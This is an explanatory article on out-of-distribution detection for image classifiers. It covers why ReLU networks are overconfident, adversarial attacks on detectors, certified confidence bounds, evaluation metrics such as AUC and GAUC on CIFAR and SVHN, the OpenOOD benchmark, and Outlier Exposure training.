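# Certified uncertainty methods for out-of-distribution detection, compared with Outlier Exposure

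## Why classifiers are confident about images they should not recognise

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to none of the classes that a classifier learned in training. An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, whatever picture it receives. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the list has ten classes, including dog, cat, frog and truck. If the network divided the probability evenly whenever the picture showed something else, a system using it could detect this and hand the case to a person or switch to a safe state. Ordinary networks often give most of the probability to one class instead.

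*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee photograph from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset to CIFAR-10 with a hundred other classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned the chimpanzee to one of its ten classes with high confidence. Outlier Exposure (OE) trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on a large set of unrelated images, and a network trained this way correctly had low confidence on the photograph. The researchers then changed each pixel value by at most a hundredth of the range from black to white, and the OE network became overconfident too.

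### Confidence as a detector

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers for an input $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}.$$

The confidence at $x$ is the largest of these probabilities. It is always at least $1/K$, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. For example, if one class's logit is 7 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, that class gets 99.2% of the probability.

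The in-distribution is the data the classifier is meant for, here photographs of the ten kinds of object. The out-distribution is data that belongs to none of the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2024 survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, separates near from far out-of-distribution (OOD) data by how closely an unseen class resembles a known one. A chimpanzee is fairly near to CIFAR-10, which contains several other mammals. Images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed in the street, are far from it.

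The simplest detector sets a threshold on the confidence, accepts every image above it and flags the rest as OOD. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested this rule on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its mean confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on SVHN, 76.4% on CIFAR-100 and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. On average, the network was more confident about digits and noise than about the CIFAR-100 animals and objects, which resemble its own classes. Mean confidence was highest on CIFAR-10, but the distributions overlapped so much that a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78.3% of the SVHN images and 71.5% of those from CIFAR-100.

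Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss function that rewards a high probability for the correct class on the training images. It has no term for any other image, so the network's confidence on other images is a by-product of training, and there is no reason to expect it to be low.

### The overconfidence theorem

Hein and colleagues also proved that ReLU networks are almost always extremely confident about inputs far enough from the training data. The units in these networks pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

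For a given input, each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network applies a fixed sequence of linear maps and added constants, which is equivalent to one affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ and $a$ depend on the pattern. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many regions with one affine function on each. The regions are convex polytopes (shapes with flat sides and no dents). Some of them must extend to infinity, because finitely many bounded regions could not fill the space.

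Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ travels outward along a ray from the origin. A ray that has left a convex region cannot enter it again. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must reach a last one and stay there. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to the class. Call $k^*$ the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Its logit pulls away from all the others at a constant rate, and its probability is

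$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

The factor multiplying $\alpha$ is negative in every exponent, so each term of the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem holds for "almost" every direction because two classes can tie for the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Directions with such ties have measure zero, so a direction picked at random has zero probability of being one. The theorem also assumes that no region has a matrix $V$ with two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition and can hardly imagine it failing in a normally trained network. If it did fail in some region, the theorem would not apply only there.

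A classifier with two inputs and two classes shows the mechanism. Let the logits be $f_1(x) = x_1$ and $f_2(x) = -x_1$. Both are linear everywhere, so there is a single region, and the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-2|x_1|})$. This is 73% at (0.5, 0.5), 88% at (1, 1) and 99.995% at (5, 5), even if every training point lies within a unit of the origin. The confidence grows with the distance from the decision boundary, the line $x_1 = 0$, regardless of the distance from the training data. It stays at 50% only along that line. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides the logits by a constant, but this only moves the high confidence farther from the boundary. With a constant of 10, the classifier reaches 99.995% at (50, 50).

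This overconfidence comes from the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that it does not occur far from the training data in radial basis function networks, where each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all these points, the bumps vanish, the logits become equal, and the confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

### Images do not go to infinity

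Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a CIFAR image, with 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, is a point in a box with 3,072 dimensions. A ray from the origin soon leaves this box, perhaps long before the confidence comes near 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They tested how much of the effect remains by multiplying uniform random noise by a factor $\alpha$ and searching for the smallest $\alpha$ that brought a network to 99.9% confidence. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network the median factor was 8.1, which puts the input well outside the box.

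They then projected the scaled inputs back into the box by setting every value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, roughly seven eighths of the values reach full brightness, producing a mostly white square with coloured specks. The ordinary network gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these squares.

Overconfidence also occurs on valid images, but no theorem makes it inevitable there, and training can reduce it. A CIFAR-10 network that the same researchers had trained for low confidence around noise images was overconfident on only 3.4% of the projected squares. Outside the box, its confidence still reached 99.9%, as the theorem requires, at a median factor of 45.3. For pictures inside the box, such as the chimpanzee, the missing term in the loss is a more likely explanation than the theorem, although the theorem still points to a weakness in the architecture.

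### A barely visible change

Adding the missing term, as OE does, lowers the network's confidence on unrelated images but does not protect against small changes to them. The changes that matter most in this literature stay within the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which contains all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels per colour, so the radius of 0.01 in the chimpanzee example allows each value to move by at most two levels. An attacker with access to the network can compute which direction to move each pixel value to raise the confidence, take a small step that way, clip the result back into the ball, and repeat. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. The better-known adversarial examples change the predicted class, for instance from dog to cat, but here the attacker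 only needs the network to be confident enough in any class for the detector to accept the image.

Such small steps are enough because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives each class a probability of 50% on a CIFAR-sized image, and the difference between its logits has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on each of the 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the difference by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1, and the confidence rises to 96%.

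Real networks show the same weakness even on noise, which should be the easiest case. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give even probabilities on noise images, and its mean confidence on fresh noise was 10.0%, the lowest possible value. They then searched within a large radius of 0.3 around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident, and the mean rose to 98.5%. The altered images still looked like noise. Another network, trained on noise already altered in this way (adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET), kept the mean at 11.2% under the same search. But on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, its mean confidence was 76.4%, the same as that of a normally trained network.

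### What a certificate proves

ACET's 11.2% comes from an attack of 200 steps per image, five times as many as in training. That is good evidence, but an attack that finds an image with confidence $c$ proves only that the worst case in the ball is at least $c$. A stronger attack might find a higher confidence, and Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that many defences against ordinary adversarial examples were broken by later attacks.

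A certificate is a proven upper bound on the confidence for every input in a stated region. If the bound is $u$, no attack, known or unknown, can push the confidence above $u$ without leaving the region. For the chimpanzee and a radius of 0.01, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved a bound of 22.7% for one of their own networks, trained with a method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). With any threshold above 22.7%, the detector therefore flags every version of the picture within that radius. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as 0.02. The true worst case lies between the highest confidence that an attack has found and the bound, and the gap can be wide. A bound of 100% holds for every network, so it gives no information. A high bound does not show that a network is vulnerable, because the calculation may be loose.

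In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) proved a confidence bound that applies to all inputs far enough from the training data, rather than only to those inside a ball. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines a ReLU network with density models of the in- and out-distribution. Once an input is further than a computable distance from every training image, no class receives a confidence above $(1+\epsilon)/K$, for any $\epsilon > 0$ chosen in advance. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires a greater distance. This fixes the defect described by the overconfidence theorem, but it may not help with photographs, because points that far from the training images may all lie outside the range of valid pixel values.

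To guard against an attacker who starts from a particular picture, a certificate needs to cover the ball around that picture. Meinke and Hein also derived such a bound for CCU and tested it around images of uniform noise. They attacked a range of other detectors inside balls where CCU provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum confidence, and each of those detectors failed on at least one image collection. But noise is very unlike photographs, and the CCU bound is too weak to be useful around images that resemble the in-distribution data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues altered the chimpanzee image, CCU became overconfident, as did OE.

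Conformal methods offer a different guarantee, which limits false alarms. They hold out $v$ in-distribution images from training and give a new image the p-value $(1+n)/(1+v)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out images whose confidence is no higher than the new image's. Flagging every image with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, on average over possible held-out sets. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, tighten the cut-off so that the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the particular held-out set used, which is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The proof works for any score, even a useless one, so it does not limit misses. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, plain softmax confidence at 5% false alarms caught 74.9% of SVHN images but only 32.6%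 of CIFAR-100 images. The guarantee also assumes that new in-distribution images come from the same source as the held-out ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a preprint by an independent researcher, reports 19.4% false alarms at a nominal 10% when the detector's threshold came from training data and the test data had drifted. The guarantee does not cover a manipulated chimpanzee image, because the image is not a random draw from the in-distribution. Its maker has raised the confidence that the p-value ranks, so the detector accepts it, and this miss does not change the false-alarm rate.

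## How detectors are tested on CIFAR and SVHN pairs

The standard test of a detector uses two image datasets. Researchers train a classifier on the first, compute its confidence on test images from both, and measure how well the confidence separates the two groups of images. In "CIFAR-10 against SVHN", CIFAR-10 is the training dataset and SVHN provides the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random in-distribution test image gets a higher confidence than a random OOD image.

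### The image sets and their pairs

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, with 500 training images each. SVHN has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images, each centered on a digit from 0 to 9 that determines its class. Images in all three datasets are the same size, so a network trained on one dataset can process the others without resizing.

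CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the standard near pair. Both sets are drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that they therefore differ very little except in their classes. A detector cannot rely on differences in picture quality or framing and has to recognise the content. The content is often similar too, since CIFAR-100 has wolves, leopards and pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has dogs, cats and trucks. At this resolution, few of the details that separate a wolf from a dog are visible.

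SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics, such as the distribution of colours and edges. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is therefore a far pair, and usually easier than CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUC of 84.3% against CIFAR-100 and 87.7% against SVHN. Training on outliers widened the gap between the two.

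Detection is even easier when the network is trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10. In the same tests, an ordinary SVHN network reached 95.2%, and OE raised this to 100.0% after rounding. Every SVHN training image shows a digit, so a photograph of a frog has almost nothing in common with them. The training outliers probably also help, because they are mostly photographs of objects and animals and look far more like CIFAR-10 images than house numbers. By this measure, the task is nearly solved, but only for unaltered images.

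Datasets are labeled "near" or "far" by their content, and the far ones aren't always easier to detect. When Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary CIFAR-100 networks, plain confidence had an average AUC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

Most papers on certified methods add a few companion sets. LSUN classroom consists of photographs of classrooms, reduced to CIFAR size. Its test set has only 300 images, so a single image can move the AUC by a third of a percentage point. Uniform noise consists of images whose pixel values are drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. Smooth noise is blurred random noise, in which neighbouring pixels are similar, as they are in photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues used uniform noise. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), which introduced the certified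 method ProoD, used smooth noise.

### Measures for unaltered images

Write $h(x)$ for the score of an image, here its confidence, and let $x$ be a random in-distribution image and $z$ a random OOD image. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(h(x) > h(z)\big).$$

On finite test sets, the AUC is the share of all pairs of one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution image in which the in-distribution image has the higher score. It needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores.

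If the score contains no information about which set an image comes from, each image of a pair is equally likely to have the higher score, and the AUC is 50%. Standard software counts a tie as half a success, so a classifier that gives 10% to every class for every image also gets 50%. Rounding can cause ties too. In 32-bit arithmetic, if one logit exceeds nine equal ones by 20, the confidence rounds to exactly 1. A network that gave every image this confidence would get an AUC of 50% without distinguishing any of them, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a conservative AUC that counts ties as failures. For the models in their paper, the two versions agree.

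FPR95 measures performance at one threshold. Let $t$ be the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images:

$$P\big(h(x) \geq t\big) = 0.95, \qquad \mathrm{FPR95} = P\big(h(z) \geq t\big).$$

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. Hein and colleagues' ordinary network had an FPR95 of 78.3% on SVHN.

Some papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a tenth of the OOD images score above every in-distribution image and the rest score below all of them. FPR95 is 10% by the first definition. It is 100% by the second, because the threshold has to be above every in-distribution score to catch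 95% of the OOD images. The AUC is 90% under either convention.

### Worst-case AUC and its two bounds

An attacker may replace each OOD image $z$ with any valid image in the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it, written $B(z)$. The worst-case AUC gives every OOD image the highest score in its ball:

$$\mathrm{WCAUC} = P\Big(h(x) > \max_{z' \in B(z)} h(z')\Big).$$

The attacker works on each OOD image separately and cannot choose which image to start from. Meinke and colleagues decided against letting the attacker choose the worst image in the whole out-distribution, because a single high-confidence image would push the result close to zero.

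The worst-case AUC is computed with the in-distribution images unaltered. An attacker could also lower the confidence on an in-distribution photo of a dog until the detector flags it, but Meinke and colleagues left this out because robustness on the in-distribution usually lowers accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and 0.03 with SVHN, so their worst-case scores for the two reflect attacks of different strength.

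Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a network of realistic size, but it lies between the score $\underline{h}(z)$ that an attack reaches and the certified bound $\overline{h}(z)$:

$$\underline{h}(z) \;\leq\; \max_{z' \in B(z)} h(z') \;\leq\; \overline{h}(z).$$

Take any in-distribution image $x$. If $h(x)$ is above $\overline{h}(z)$, it is also above the true maximum, and if it is above the true maximum, it is also above $\underline{h}(z)$. Every pair that counts as a success with the certified bound therefore counts with the true maximum, and every pair that counts with the true maximum counts after the attack. Averaging over all pairs gives

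$$\underbrace{P\big(h(x) > \overline{h}(z)\big)}_{\text{GAUC}} \;\leq\; \mathrm{WCAUC} \;\leq\; \underbrace{P\big(h(x) > \underline{h}(z)\big)}_{\text{AAUC}}.$$

The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) is a proven lower bound on the worst-case AUC. The adversarial AUC (AAUC) is an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. If the attack keeps the original image whenever it finds nothing better, the AAUC is also no higher than the clean AUC.

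Take three in-distribution images with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD images, A and B. This makes six pairs.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Successes with A | Successes with B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | AUC = 5/6 |
| After an attack | 0.6 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 | AAUC = 3/6 |
| Certified bound | 0.7 | 0.95 | 2 | 0 | GAUC = 2/6 |

The worst-case AUC lies between 33% and 50%. The true maximum for A is between 0.6 and 0.7. No in-distribution confidence falls in that range, so two successes are certain and the remaining uncertainty about A does not affect the AUC. The maximum for B is between 0.85 and 0.95. If it reaches 0.9, the worst-case AUC equals the GAUC, and otherwise it equals the AAUC.

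FPR95 is much worse in the same example. With only three in-distribution images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.4. At that threshold, the detector accepts one of the two unaltered OOD images, and it accepts both after the attack. A certified bound of 0.7 still helps the AUC, because many in-distribution images may score higher, but it doesn't help FPR95 if the least confident in-distribution images lower the threshold to 0.4. Meinke and colleagues found that no current method, including their own, gave a useful provable limit on FPR95 under attack, so papers on certified methods rely on the GAUC.

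### Reading scores below 50%

The symmetry argument that makes 50% the chance level fails under attack, because the attack changes only the OOD images and only raises their scores. If it can raise every OOD score above every in-distribution score, the AAUC is 0. Attacks on ordinary networks and on networks trained with OE often bring the AAUC close to 0. A detector with an AAUC of 40% still ranks 40% of the pairs correctly against that attack, which is much better than 0.

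The GAUC should be read together with the clean AUC, because a high worst-case score does not by itself prove that a detector is useful. For example, perturbing an image within a ball of radius 0.01 can change its average brightness by at most 0.01. If average brightness had the same distribution in both image sets, a detector based on it would have a clean AUC of 50%, no better than chance, and a GAUC only slightly lower.

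A GAUC of 0 may mean only that no proof exists. Without a certificate, the only valid upper bound on the confidence is 100%, which no in-distribution image exceeds. Meinke and colleagues therefore report 0 for every method that offers no guarantee, even where attacks on it mostly fail.

Attacks also take a lot of computation, so both groups ran them on 1,000 random images from each large OOD set. Because each image contributes between 0 and 1 to the average, the standard error from sampling is at most 1.6 percentage points for these sets and 2.9 for the 300 classroom images. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed the GAUC on the full test sets and the AAUC on the smaller samples. The inequality between the two is guaranteed only when both use the same images, so sampling could partly explain a very small gap in their results.

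### When an attack finds no slope

The AAUC is only as informative as the attack used to compute it, and attacks on OOD detectors can fail where the confidence is flat. Projected gradient descent follows the slope of the confidence, but methods that train for low confidence around outliers are meant to flatten the network there. In a ReLU network, the slope can be exactly zero. If every unit in some layer receives a negative input, they all output zero, and a small change to the image has no effect on anything after that layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that this is less of a problem for ordinary adversarial examples, because a network that classifies well is unlikely to be completely flat around images of its own classes.

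A one-pixel example shows how this can mislead. Let the confidence be

$$c(x) = 0.1 + 5\max(0,\, x - 0.4)$$

for a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 0.5. An attacker starts at 0.2 and may move by up to 0.3. The slope at 0.2 is zero, so a gradient attack stays where it is and reports a worst case of 10%. The true maximum, at 0.5, is 60%. A random starting point between 0 and 0.5 lands on the slope one time in five, and five random starts all miss it about one time in three. In many dimensions the odds can be far worse. If the confidence began to rise only where ten such pixel values all exceeded 0.4, a random start would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

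This is called gradient masking, and it makes a fragile detector look robust. The usual remedy is to run several attacks and keep the highest confidence any of them finds for each image. The attacks may start from random points in the ball, from versions of the image with altered contrast, or from altered images that already fooled other networks. Some use no gradients, only the network's confidence as they change the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CEDA, a close relative of OE, seemed much more robust when they left out the starting points taken from other networks. They warned that even with these precautions, their AAUC might be too high for some methods.

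A GAUC does not have this problem because its calculation does not involve searching for an image. If the GAUC is just below the AAUC, the attack was strong and the certificate was tight. A wide gap is harder to interpret because either a weak attack or a loose certificate could cause it.

### Tuning without the test outliers

Many detectors have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by the researcher rather than learned by the network. Zhang and colleagues name several earlier papers that chose them using the test images, including the outliers, which makes the results too optimistic. A deployed detector will meet images that nobody anticipated, and the best setting for SVHN may work poorly on them. The rule is therefore to fix all settings before looking at any test outliers and to use the same settings for every test set.

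Bitterwolf and colleagues follow this rule by training each model once per in-distribution dataset, without adapting it to individual OOD sets. Meinke and colleagues chose their method's one adjustable setting using results on a subset of the training outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* instead reserves separate validation images. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 images from the official test set and 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. The Tiny ImageNet images come from 20 categories that do not appear among the test outliers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tunes its detector on the same validation images.

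Other images from Tiny ImageNet serve as a near-OOD test set, though, so the validation images still show what kind of image the detector will be tested on. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) avoids this by randomly choosing some in-distribution classes to use as outliers.

### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD is the closest thing the field has to a standard. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than a hundred papers and found no consistent choice of image sets. Some sets made the task trivial, such as resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that contain obvious artefacts. The first version of OpenOOD was also flawed because some categories appeared in both the training and test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification of known objects.

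Version 1.5 separates near test sets from far ones. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets are SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), a collection of textures, and Places365 (photographs of scenes). The researchers removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR. For CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets stay the same. Methods that need training outliers receive images from 597 ImageNet categories that do not occur in any test set. For each method, the researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, three times. The main results are average AUCs over the near sets and over the far sets.

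Such averages can hide how a detector does on each set. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the sets separately, and the AUC for OpenMax, an older detector, is almost the same on Tiny ImageNet, a near set (88.3%), as on Places365, a far set (88.6%). The training outliers also favour some tests. OE has the highest near score of all methods on CIFAR-100, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

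OpenOOD's developers announced a second version that would extend the benchmark to object detection, image segmentation and text. Papers from 2026, including *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still use the near and far sets of version 1.5. Newer benchmarks mostly add other kinds of images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines OpenOOD with the medical images of OpenMIBOOD and the industrial images of ICONIC-444, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its test outliers from the ImageNet validation set.

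OpenOOD's results table covers OE and three other methods that train on outliers, but not CCU, GOOD or ProoD. All its measures use images without adversarial changes, so it reports neither an AAUC nor a GAUC. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can easily defeat existing detectors and leave the problem to later work. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) addresses part of that problem. It uses the OpenOOD sets with attacks that raise the score on OOD images and lower it on in-distribution images. The results are comparable in kind to the AAUC, not to the GAUC.

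The words "robust" and "worst-case" do not always refer to an attacker. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports a "worst-case AUROC" (AUROC is another abbreviation for the AUC), which is the lowest score among several combinations of network and image set.

Comparisons between certified methods and OE therefore have to come from the papers on certified methods, where both were trained on the same outliers. Comparing an OE score from OpenOOD with a ProoD score from Meinke and colleagues would mix two sets of training outliers, and the difference might have little to do with the certificate.

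## Outlier Exposure, the baseline

Outlier Exposure (OE) changes how a classifier is trained but keeps the same detector, a threshold on the classifier's confidence. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed adding a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier for giving every class equal probability on unrelated images, called training outliers. These images need no labels, so they are easy to collect.

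### The loss

For a classifier with $K$ classes and probabilities $p_k$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on an image $x$ with label $y$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction for an outlier $z$.

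Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier 99.1% for one class and 0.1% for each of the other nine. The negative logarithms are 0.009 for the first class and 6.908 for each of the others, so the outlier term is (0.009 + 9 × 6.908)/10, or 6.22. If the network gives 10% to every class, all ten negative logarithms are 2.303 and the term is 2.30, its lowest possible value. Nearly all of the 6.22 comes from the nine small probabilities, so the term mainly penalizes the network for giving classes probabilities near zero.

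The slope of the outlier term with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. In the example, this is 0.891 for the favoured class and −0.099 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the favoured class's logit and raises the other nine, and the slopes are zero only when all ten logits are equal. In-distribution images have the opposite effect, because their loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises. To keep both terms low, the network has to learn features that separate the two kinds of images.

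### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way, using the new loss for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) with $\lambda = 0.5$. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures scraped from the web. To choose $\lambda$ without looking at test outliers, they used noise and damaged in-distribution images, such as photographs cut into 16 squares and shuffled. Their AUCs, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

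| Trained on | Tested against | Ordinary network | After OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |

OE helped a great deal on the far pairs and on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but hardly at all on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning with OE raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since the outliers used to produce them are no longer officially available.

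### Why low confidence carries over

None of the test outliers appear in training, so the network's low confidence on them needs explaining. One plausible explanation depends on how the network satisfies the loss. It can learn a trait that the training outliers share and lower its confidence whenever that trait is present, or it can reserve high confidence for images that show the features of its own classes. Only the second way helps with new kinds of outliers, and training is unlikely to produce it if the first is easy to learn.

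Several experiments fit this account. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Using images from a generative network trained to imitate data near the classifier's decision boundary raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean AUC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on real, varied images raised it to 97.2%.

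House numbers are also too uniform to serve as outliers for CIFAR-10. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained an OE network with SVHN house numbers as its only outliers. Its FPR95 was 0.03% on SVHN test images but 60.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.9% on CIFAR-100 for an ordinary network. They also found that resizing the outliers with a different interpolation method from the one used for the in-distribution images ruined the training. The network learned to detect the resizing, so its outlier loss fell almost to the minimum, but this did not carry over to the test sets.

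The variety of training outliers seems to matter more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUC, depends on how rare outliers are. The area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Cutting the outliers drawn from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to 50,000 images made a negligible difference.

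The training outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers, at least when the in-distribution is as narrow as SVHN. A digit classifier trained with photographs as outliers became better at rejecting letters and emojis, with the AUC rising from 97.9% to 100.0% (rounded) on letters and from 96.4% to 99.8% on emojis. These gains are empirical, and no result guarantees low confidence on kinds of images that the training outliers don't represent.

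### What the confidence of an OE network estimates

The 2022 paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues asks what an ideal network would output if it minimised the OE loss perfectly. Mix the in-distribution and the training outliers in equal parts, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, and draw an image $x$. Let $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ be the probability that it comes from the in-distribution, and $p(k \mid x, \text{in})$ the probability that it then belongs to class $k$. If the network outputs the probabilities $q_k$, its expected loss at $x$ is proportional to

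$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}\Big]\log q_k.$$

The numbers in brackets add up to 1, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the target. The best $q_k$ is therefore the bracket itself, and the confidence of the ideal network is

$$\frac{1}{K} + p(\text{in}\mid x)\Big[\max_k p(k\mid x,\text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\Big].$$

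OE estimates both the probability that an image is in-distribution and the probability of each class if it is. Its confidence is high only when the image is probably in-distribution and one class is much more likely than the others. With ten classes, an image that has a 20% chance of being in-distribution, and a 95% chance of being a dog if it is, gets a confidence of 27%. If the chance of being in-distribution is 90% instead, the confidence is 86.5%. Changing $\lambda$ only changes the proportion of outliers in the assumed mixture.

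Other methods that train on outliers estimate the same quantities. Some add a class for outliers, and the probability of that class is ideally $1 - p(\text{in}\mid x)$. A binary discriminator, a network with a single in-or-out output, estimates $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ directly. Energy-based detection scores an image by $\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where the $f_k$ are the logits, and trains the network to make this score high on in-distribution images and low on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, this score ranks images in the same order as the discriminator.

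They then compared several of these methods over five combinations of in-distribution data and training outliers. The mean FPR95 was 60.8% for an ordinary network, 19.5% for OE, between 19.3% and 19.6% for the extra class, depending on the score, and 18.4% for a discriminator and classifier that shared one network. The small differences among the methods trained with outliers suggest that much of the benefit comes from the outliers, and less from the particular loss.

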